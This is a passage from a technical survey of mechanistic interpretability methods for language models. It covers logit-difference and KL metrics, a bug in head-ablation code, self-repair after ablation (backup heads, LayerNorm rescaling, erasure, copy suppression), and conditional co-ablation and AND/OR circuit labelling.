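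In denoising experiments, the logit difference can make a patch that damages the model look like a partial restoration. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that damages the model so badly that it no longer prefers either name moves the logit difference from −3 to 0. The component appears to restore half of the behaviour, but the patch has only destroyed the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Looking at each name's log probability separately exposes this, because a real restoration raises the probability of the correct name, "Mary".

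KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with the clean one, so it does not require choosing particular answers. It penalizes deviations in either direction, which stops a circuit from scoring well merely because it leaves out the heads that oppose the right answer. However, it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Computing several measures from the same run takes very little extra compute, and disagreement between them is often the first sign of a problem.

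### An audit of head ablation

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that an existing program for zeroing heads did not remove individual heads. In GPT-2 small, each of the twelve heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The program set 64 of the 768 numbers to zero after the multiplication, when each number can contain contributions from all twelve heads.

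Removing a head by zeroing requires zeroing its output before the output matrix mixes the heads. Suppose a layer has two heads that produce single numbers $a$ and $b$, and the output matrix turns them into $(a+b,\ a-b)$. Zeroing the first coordinate to "remove head 1" leaves $(0,\ a-b)$, so head 1 still affects the stream and head 2 loses half of its contribution. Setting $a$ to zero before the multiplication instead leaves $(b,\ -b)$, which is head 2's full contribution.

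Huang compared the two methods on a copying task, in which the model sees four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The two methods' scores for the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. The faulty code runs without an error message and produces a plausible ranking, so only a direct test of what it zeroes would reveal the problem.

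The audit also shows that accuracy can hide the effects of an ablation. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying problems correctly and none of the simple additions that Huang used for comparison. An ablation can't lower a score of zero, and on the copying task, ablating a head could greatly reduce the model's confidence without changing any answers. Huang therefore used the log probability of the correct answer, which could still fall on both tasks because it averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on addition.

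With the corrected method, Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying problems, then measured them on 100 new ones to guard against picking heads that only looked important by chance. To see whether any five heads would have done as well, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five, and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five.

| Heads removed | Average loss of log probability per head on new problems |
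|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Random heads | 0.029 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

None of the random sets matched the selected heads. This is strong evidence that removing these heads one at a time harms copying, but not that the heads do the copying. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where a disturbance can affect everything that follows. None is among the four Induction heads of the IOI circuit, although induction heads are known for continuing repeated sequences. One possible reason is that the model has several such heads, so removing one has little effect.

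To test whether the harm was specific to copying, Huang subtracted the heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, and 7.8% of random head sets had a difference at least that large. In a larger run with 500 problems per task, planned in advance, the difference fell to 0.056, which 27.4% of random sets matched or exceeded. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed this test. Addition is an awkward comparison for a model that can't add, because a change in the log probability of a sum it never gets right may have little to do with arithmetic. Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that part of the measured effect could come from setting the heads to an unnatural value.

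Other work confirms that components can pass a comparison with random ones without being specific to a task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and compared each with random components of the same number and type. Most circuits passed. But with one of their two discovery methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuit for a different task. These circuits consisted largely of MLP layers that every task needs.

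Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, address the same problem by requiring two kinds of evidence when they select heads. Ablating the heads must weaken the model's response to a change in the prompt, and patching in their average output from the opposite kind of prompt must reproduce that response. A head that merely breaks the model when ablated should fail the second requirement. They selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using artificial strings of symbols. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy on questions in ordinary English by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

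Random controls protect only against false positives. A head may perform the function in the intact model even if ablating it does no more damage than ablating a random head, because other heads can compensate for its loss.

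## Self-repair after an ablation

When a researcher ablates a component, later components often change their outputs in ways that offset the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It makes the ablated component look less important than it was, and it can involve components that seemed to do little in the intact model. Measuring self-repair requires separating two kinds of effect.

### Direct and total effect

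The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when everything downstream recomputes, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. The direct effect is the change that would occur if every other component kept its original output. A researcher can calculate it without a second run, because the final residual stream is a sum. If a component adds the vector $h$ to the stream at the last position, it directly contributes

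$$\text{DE} = \frac{\langle h, L\rangle}{S}$$

to the answer's logit. Here $L$ is the direction that raises that logit, and $S$ is the spread by which the final layer normalization divides, held at its original value. An S-Inhibition head has a large total effect on IOI but very little direct effect, since it acts through the Name Movers.

If nothing downstream responds to an ablation, the two effects are equal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

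$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablation removes all of it. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. A negative value for a head that supported the answer means later components also did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage. Their definition measures only the repair of direct effects, not whether anything replaces the signal from an S-Inhibition head.

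### The hand-off in the IOI circuit

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding backup components. The paper measures how direct contributions to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" change in GPT-2 small when the three Name Movers are set to zero. The row for everything else, mainly the MLPs, is the remainder after subtracting the heads' contributions.

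| Source | Intact model | Name Movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 Backup Name Movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| **Logit difference** | **2.57** | **2.29** | **−0.28** |

The ablation removed a direct contribution of 2.52 to the logit difference, which fell by only 0.28. Self-repair therefore made up for 2.24 of the loss, or 89%. The backups tripled their contribution, but the other 133 heads provided slightly more of the repair than the backups did. These other heads include the two Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of "Mary" in the intact model.

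To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers again and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, but this drop varied so much between sets of prompts (a standard deviation of 0.37) that it is a weak comparison. The backups account for part of the repair, but the loss from freezing them is only about half of their extra direct contribution, probably because other components also compensate for the frozen backups.

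Head 10.6 is a backup head. In the intact model, it already gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.29 but contributes only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the Name Movers are ablated, it contributes 0.21. A researcher looking at an attention map would have considered this head a candidate, but would probably have dismissed it after ablating it alone in the intact model.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a much larger model and on a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that require factual recall, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of a whole attention layer at the last position with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

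McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, which is the effect of losing only that layer's own contribution. Since an ablation may also disrupt later layers, the total effect should be at least as large. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this response after the Hydra, the mythical monster that regrows its severed heads.

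They also found a second kind of compensation, in late MLP layers. These layers often lower the logit of the model's most likely token, but they lower it by less when an attention layer that promotes this token is ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. After an ablation of layer 23 (out of 32), almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs, while after ablations in earlier layers, more of it came from later attention layers.

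### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing an entire attention layer is a drastic intervention, and factual recall is a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads in Llama-7B and several Pythia and GPT-2 models, using ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. To focus on cases where the head was doing something relevant, they averaged over the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest.

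In every model, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Even for a head that later components repair on average, the correct token's logit could fall by nearly the head's full direct effect on one token and rise on another. A rise means that the model did better without a head that had been supporting the right answer. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much the ablation would change the logit.

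Partial repair is less of a problem for circuit searches than complete repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so those few should still stand out even if an ablation understates their effects. Components near the threshold for inclusion are more likely to be misjudged, because later components may repair one of them much more than another. On narrow tasks, repair can be nearly complete, as with the Name Movers.

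### Repair through layer normalization

Pythia runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no attention or MLP layer comes after the heads in its last layer. Some of these heads still showed self-repair. The final layer normalization was the only later step that could have compensated for the ablation.

The repair follows from the division by $S$. If the final stream is $r$, the answer's logit is $\langle r, L\rangle / S$. An ablation changes the stream by $\Delta h$, which also changes the scale from $S$ to $S'$. The new logit is $\langle r + \Delta h, L\rangle / S'$, and subtracting the old one gives

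$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the ablation shortens the stream, $S'$ is smaller than $S$, and the first term amplifies the logit that the rest of the model had built up. Suppose the logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.24 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.27. The 2% change in scale has repaired almost half of the loss without any other component behaving differently.

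Ablating a head that strongly supports the answer tends to shorten the residual stream, because the head usually writes in a similar direction to other components and its replacement usually doesn't. Rushing and Nanda tested this with head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm scale shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text, 99% when they used the mean and 100% when they used zero. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been supporting that token.

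Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism accounts for roughly 30% of self-repair, but they treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a measurement. They calculated the repair as a share of the head's direct effect, not as a share of all self-repair. They also capped each token's value between 0 and 100%, because the uncapped values were too extreme to average.

The change in layer normalization's scale affects a logit difference less, because it multiplies only the gap between two logits. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.05 to the IOI difference of 2.57. The change in scale also doesn't explain the IOI backups. Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with layer normalization held at its original scale, and the backups kept about 80% of the importance they had gained when the Name Movers were removed.

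### Neurons that stop erasing

The late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues observed partly cancel what earlier components wrote, which is called erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The remaining 0.7 counts as self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda call this kind of self-repair anti-erasure.

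They looked for the neurons responsible for the repair in the final MLP layer of four models. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards, as this account predicts. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each layer, yet after head 30.8 was ablated, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

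The neurons involved in the repair change with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was largest. About 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed their contribution slightly, and these changes largely cancelled out. A researcher therefore can't remove this source of repair by disabling a fixed set of erasing neurons.

### Copy suppression

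Attention heads can also erase. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain how head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two Negative Name Movers, does so on ordinary text:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head's query carries this prediction, so the head attends to the earlier "love".
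3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would output if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 85% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. When the query contained a prediction of a token, that same token was the head's strongest match in 96% of cases. When they removed everything except copy suppression from the head's output, the head kept 77% of its effect on the model's predictions.

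In an IOI sentence, the Name Movers predict "Mary", and the Negative Name Movers attend to "Mary" and lower its score. If a researcher ablates the Name Movers, the Negative Name Movers have much less of a prediction to suppress, so they subtract less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two Negative Name Movers. This helps explain why so much of the repair in Gong and colleagues' experiment came from outside the eight backups.

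The Name Movers' output makes the Negative Name Movers attend more to the predicted name, but it makes the Backup Name Movers attend less to it. Without that output, the backups attend more strongly to "Mary" and copy the name. The signal that normally reduces their attention is less clear. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the Name Movers' output that points towards the logit of "Mary", most of the backups hardly changed, so something else in the output must control them.

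Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how the mechanisms add up. They ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name in IOI sentences, and divided the repair into three parts:

$$\text{repair} = \text{weaker copy suppression} + \text{response of other components} + \text{normalization}$$

Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression and 0.51 from other heads and MLPs, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. The 0.51 is a net figure that combines the effects of backup heads and of neurons that stop erasing, so it doesn't show how much the backup heads contributed.

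### Backup or by-product?

McGrath and colleagues show why the difference between erasure and replacement matters with a simple model in which one component outputs 1 and a later one responds to it. Under erasure, the later component outputs −1 whenever the first is active, so the total is 0 with or without the first. Under replacement, the later component outputs 0 while the first is active and 1 when it is missing, so the total is always 1. Ablating the first component leaves the total unchanged in either case. That result is accurate under erasure, because the component made no net difference to the output, but under replacement it is a false negative for anyone who wants to know which component produces the answer on an ordinary run.

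Repair through layer normalization is clearly a by-product, since dividing by a smaller number requires no mechanism for handling damage. Copy suppression and erasure also operate in the intact model, and an ablation gives them less to cancel. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way, with later components always acting as counterweights and none switching on in response to damage.

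They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to their value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the right verdict. The contributions followed straight lines:

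$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

An emergency backup should stay flat until the signal becomes weak enough and then rise. A straight line suggests that the same connection operates before and after the ablation. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, with a negative slope. Lines fitted to three settings predicted two intermediate settings with a median error of 9% of the unit's range. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads tested followed the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

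Gong and colleagues' data are consistent with this. They weakened the Name Movers in steps of 25% and measured the damage from also ablating a backup at each step. The damage rose almost exactly linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, with no sign of a threshold.

But a straight line doesn't show that a response is a by-product, because training could also produce a backup that responds gradually. The definition of a counterweight also covers two different behaviours. The Negative Name Movers lower the logit for "Mary" in the intact model and lower it less after the ablation. The backups as a group already raise that logit and then raise it more. Both have negative slopes, but only the Negative Name Movers fit the idea that the ablation weakens an existing opposition. The backups behave more like replacements that the Name Movers suppress.

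Rushing and Nanda offer a different explanation for such heads, the iterative inference hypothesis, which they describe as speculative. It holds that each layer refines a draft of the final prediction in the residual stream, and that several heads can perform the same step. The first head to detect the signal for that step performs it, and its output stops later heads from repeating it. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal remains and the next head performs the step. In support, Rushing and Nanda report that the IOI backup heads also copy names on more general text, and that these heads start copying names in IOI when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. They also found heads that write less towards the answer when their own output is added to their input, as the hypothesis predicts. As evidence against it, they informally observe that induction heads and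 previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired.

### Why training would produce self-repair

A model never has its heads ablated in ordinary use, so a mechanism that only repairs such damage seems to waste parameters. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training and so trains the network not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so it can arise in other ways.

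Dropout could still make some forms of self-repair stronger. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. But the comparison doesn't isolate dropout, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits, while Pythia uses two. One of their theories is that sharing a matrix makes a model tend to repeat the current word, and that negative heads develop partly to counter this.

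McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may cause a "natural dropout", in which an update occasionally breaks a component and the model benefits from having a replacement. Self-repair can also arise without this benefit, as a by-product of a mechanism that helps on ordinary text.

Layers partly cancel each other's outputs in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This pattern emerged during training. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the earlier layer's output, the opposition changed roughly in proportion. When they removed it entirely, the next layer often wrote in the direction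 of the missing output, which looks like self-repair.

Correction between neighbouring layers was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively connect its absence to dropout, which may discourage it. GPT-2 still shows strong self-repair, so this correction can't be the only cause of self-repair.

### Self-repair in larger models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small models and may not carry over to larger ones. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models on IOI sentences, ablating enough retrieval heads in each to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

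One reason is that the smallest model had more copy suppression to release, at 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the largest. The other heads also responded less in larger models. In a separate test with a loss of about 0.8 logits, the release of copy suppression offset part of the loss, and the other heads offset about 80% of the rest in the smallest model but about 9% in the largest. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in the OPT family. If the trend holds for other tasks, ablating a head in a large model measures its direct contribution more accurately than studies of GPT-2 small would suggest.

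A production model also shows a sign of compensation. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on many heads at once, but they needed fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to do so, but they leave a closer study for future work.

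The freezing result supports their explanation. Freezing prevents every change in the other heads' attention, including changes that would have weakened the answer further. Because freezing made the intervention more effective, the blocked changes must have mostly counteracted it. The experiment doesn't show which heads compensated, or whether they were backups for this task or general name-copying heads that did more once the others stopped.

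## Joint and conditional ablation

When several heads can do the same job, ablating them one at a time may show no loss, so researchers have to ablate them in groups. Choosing the groups is hard. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Gong and colleagues needed about three seconds to ablate every head once on 48 prompts. At that speed, all the pairs would take three and a half minutes and all the triples just under three hours. But there are eleven Name Movers and backups, and 144 heads form about nine quadrillion sets of eleven. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, even the triples would take about a year.

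### Early head pruning

By 2019, researchers were already removing many attention heads at once, mainly to find out how many a model needs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews two studies from that year. Michel and colleagues zeroed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little to performance. Voita and colleagues gave every head a mask that could switch it off and trained the model with a penalty that encouraged it to use fewer heads. Both found that a model can lose most of its heads without a catastrophic drop in performance.

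Being able to remove most heads without loss doesn't show that most heads do nothing. Suppose a model has 100 heads in 50 pairs, and either head in a pair can do that pair's job. Removing any single head has no effect, and neither does removing 50 heads at once, one from each pair. Yet every head does useful work, and removing both heads in a pair loses a function. When a model is trained with masks, the remaining heads can adapt as others are removed, so the pruning result is even weaker evidence that the removed heads did nothing. A head that one task doesn't need may also matter for another.

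The IOI heads behave much like the invented pairs. Gong and colleagues compared the effect of jointly removing groups of heads with the sum of their separate effects on the logit difference, which is 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 Backup Name Movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

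Someone pruning the model for this task could remove either group with little loss in performance, but not both. For random groups of the same size, the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the separate effects.

### Induction without the induction heads

Induction is a useful test of redundancy because researchers can recognize induction heads by their attention patterns, remove them, and measure how much copying survives. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the lead author of the IOI study) runs this test on six models. It also uses only each model's weights to look for a larger group of heads to remove.

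For an earlier head that writes to the residual stream through a matrix $W$ and a later head that reads from it through a matrix $R$, the strength of the potential connection is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is zero if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier one writes to, and it approaches 1 when both concentrate on the same direction. Wang linked pairs of heads whose $C$ was unusually high for their type of connection and their distance apart, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked heads into groups. In GPT-2 small, one group of 30 heads contained all five of the heads with the strongest induction pattern.

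To measure copying, Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. Random tokens are unpredictable, so a model can do well on the second block only by copying from the first. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, where loss is the negative log probability of the correct token. In GPT-2 small, the losses were 12.61 and 0.21, a gain of 12.40. Wang used mean ablation.

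The table gives the percentage of the gain that each ablation removed. The group is the one with most of the model's induction heads. One type of random control has the same number of heads in each layer as the group, and the other has the same total number, drawn from heads outside the group. The figure for each control is the median over five random sets.

| Model | Heads in group | Top five induction heads | Group without those heads | Whole group | Control matched by layer | Control matched by size |
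|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

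Removing the top five induction heads never came close to eliminating copying. A figure above 100 means the model did worse on the second block than on the first.

GPT-2 small and medium provide the clearest evidence for the larger group. Their random controls did almost no damage, and the loss on the first block stayed within 0.2 of its normal value, so the models stopped copying without becoming generally worse on this test. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads also destroyed most of the gain, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. In GPT-2 large, the group contains a quarter of all the heads, and removing it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8. In Pythia-2.8B, the group takes up more than half of many layers, so the layer-matched control had to include 222 of the group's own heads. The size-matched control avoids this overlap, but it leaves open the possibility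 that removing any set of that many heads from those layers would have stopped the copying.

In GPT-2 medium, the top five heads account for only 4.7% of the gain. Other heads may compensate when these five are removed, or the model may have many more than five induction heads working at the same time. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case, removing the five heads leaves most of the ability intact.

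Single tests can easily miss this kind of redundancy, as a breakdown of the group in GPT-2 small shows. Removing head 4.11, one of the Previous Token heads in the IOI circuit, destroyed 1.9% of the gain. Removing the 24 other heads in the group that are not among the top five destroyed 13.5%, less than the 36.1% destroyed by removing the most damaging of five random sets of that size. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%. This may be because 4.11 and some of the 24 can each supply the previous-token signal that induction heads need.

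### Conditional co-ablation

Wang's groups are large, and many of their members may have nothing to do with copying. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, starts from a few heads whose function is already known and looks for the ones that back them up:

1. Ablate every other head on its own in the intact model and record how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the known set together, and use the damaged model as a new baseline.
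3. Ablate every other head again, this time in the damaged model.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

If $S$ is the known set, $u$ another head, and $z$ the model's logits with the heads in the subscript removed, the score is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_{\text{intact}} - z_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the average over prompts of the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. It covers the whole output, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer. Subtracting the second term removes heads that were important all along.

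With the three Name Movers as the known set, 141 heads remain, and the method takes 283 runs in addition to the intact one. The change in a head's effect on the logits is the sum of all its interactions with the known set: three that involve one Name Mover, three that involve two and one that involves all three. Measuring only the first three separately would take 567 runs. Because the 283-run method gives only the sum, it can't show which Name Mover a head backs up, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

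### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to find from the usual measurements of single heads in the intact model. Their example has a main path with the value $q$, which is 1 when the path is present and 0 when it is gone. A backup has the activation $b$, and the part of the logits that matters is

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

A third component, $n$, is also active but has no effect on the output. Both $b$ and $n$ have the value 1 in the intact model. The table shows the output in each case.

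| | Nothing else removed | $b$ removed | $n$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main path present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Main path removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

While the main path is present, $q$ is 1 and the term with $b$ disappears. The backup and the irrelevant component then have the same activation, and both have zero ablation effect and zero gradient, so any score based on those three quantities is the same for both. Once the main path is removed, only the backup affects the output.

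The proof doesn't cover every measurement of an intact model. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues identified the IOI backups fairly well by how strongly they attend to "Mary", or by whether their activity rises and falls with that of the Name Movers. The first method requires already knowing what the backups should attend to. If the corrupted prompt switches off both $q$ and $b$, denoising could also expose the backup in the example, because restoring $b$ would then change the output from 0 to 1.

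### How well the method finds backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight Backup Name Movers. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. An uninformative ranking scores 0.5.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary single ablation | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
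| Effect after the Name Movers are removed, without subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The AUC makes the ranking look more accurate than it is near the top, because most heads are easy to rule out. Only four of the top eight heads were documented backups, and about six of the top 20. Some of the others may be undocumented backups. When Gong and colleagues froze the method's top eight heads after removing the Name Movers, the logit difference fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight documented backups.

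The test also favours the method, because Wang and colleagues discovered the backups in much the same way. To check this, Gong and colleagues used only the intact model to make a second list of five likely backups, choosing heads that attend to "Mary" and can copy names but contribute little to the answer. Conditional co-ablation found these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

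The ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. To test whether removing any three important heads would disturb the model enough to produce the same ranking, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three for those that best matched the Name Movers in average depth, damage to the task and size of effect on the output. Using the 16 closest matches as the known set gave an average AUC of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

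Agreement was much weaker in a broader test, which used four starting sets (Name Movers, S-Inhibition heads, induction heads and Duplicate Token heads) with three kinds of prompt each. Gong and colleagues removed the starting set, froze each remaining head at its normal output, and counted any further loss as the repair that head had provided. The rank correlation between this repair and the growth score was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. It was 0.030 for Duplicate Token heads, 0.193 for induction heads and only 0.204 even for the Name Movers. The method can therefore place most of a known set of backups near the top while ordering the rest of the model's heads poorly.

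In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten more. Removing the ten with the highest growth scores caused more damage than removing ten random heads in every model. But in three of the eight, choosing the ten by ordinary single ablation caused even more damage, so the extra scan doesn't always improve on single ablation.

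The main limitation is that the researcher has to supply the known set. An incomplete set can still work, since one Name Mover gave an AUC of 0.94, as good as all three. Including the wrong heads does more harm. Adding four unrelated heads to the Name Movers lowered the AUC to 0.74. When a function is overdetermined, single ablations may reveal no head to start from. Groups derived from weights, such as Wang's, could then provide a starting point.

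### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues look for redundancy without a known set. Because noising finds AND gates and denoising finds OR gates, they run the same circuit search in both directions and label each connection according to which search kept it:

| Noising search | Denoising search | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | Drops it | AND |
| Drops it | Keeps it | OR |
| Keeps it | Keeps it | ADDER |

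The final circuit contains all three kinds. Running two searches takes about twice as much work as running one, but far less work than testing combinations of connections.

A noising search can find part of an OR gate by accident. Suppose either A or B is enough to activate C, and the search tests connections one after another, leaving out those that seem unnecessary. It removes A first and C stays active, so it leaves A out. With A gone, removing B shuts C down, so the search keeps B. Had it started with B, it would have kept A. The resulting circuit works either way, but the order of the search determines which input it contains. A search that rewards small circuits also tends to keep only one input, since either is enough to activate C.

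This predicts that noising circuits will vary from run to run, and Chen and colleagues found that they do. For each search method, they extracted 30 circuits using different random seeds. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections in GPT-2 small, two circuits from an ordinary step-by-step noising search differed in about 22 more connections, on average, than two from the combined search. With a method that learns which connections to keep, this gap was about 90 connections. Across three tasks, removing a combined circuit from the model also did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, which suggests that removing the noising circuit left working alternatives in the model.

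In the IOI circuit, the OR gates almost always joined connections from heads with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined connections from heads with different functions. This matches what Heimersheim and Nanda expected.

However, the labels depend partly on the search settings and method. If the noising search keeps more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER inputs will appear only in the noising results and look like AND inputs. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the two circuits about the same size, but a model may not have equally many AND and OR inputs. Step-by-step search found nearly equal numbers of the three types, whereas methods that learn which connections to keep found many more ADDERs. The proportions are therefore not a reliable measure of how redundant a model is.

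The three labels also don't cover every arrangement. An XOR gate is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Changing one input changes the output whether both started on or both started off, so the method would label the gate an ADDER. The two-of-three gate would be missing from both lists if the searches tested each input separately.

### Does the architecture matter?

Most of this evidence comes from models with standard multi-head attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values to save memory. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia, which uses the standard form, with Qwen2.5, which uses the grouped form. For IOI, induction and factual recall, Qwen2.5's circuits were far more concentrated and more stable than those of similarly sized Pythia models. In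 Qwen2.5 models above a certain size, the factual recall circuit collapsed to a single bottleneck.

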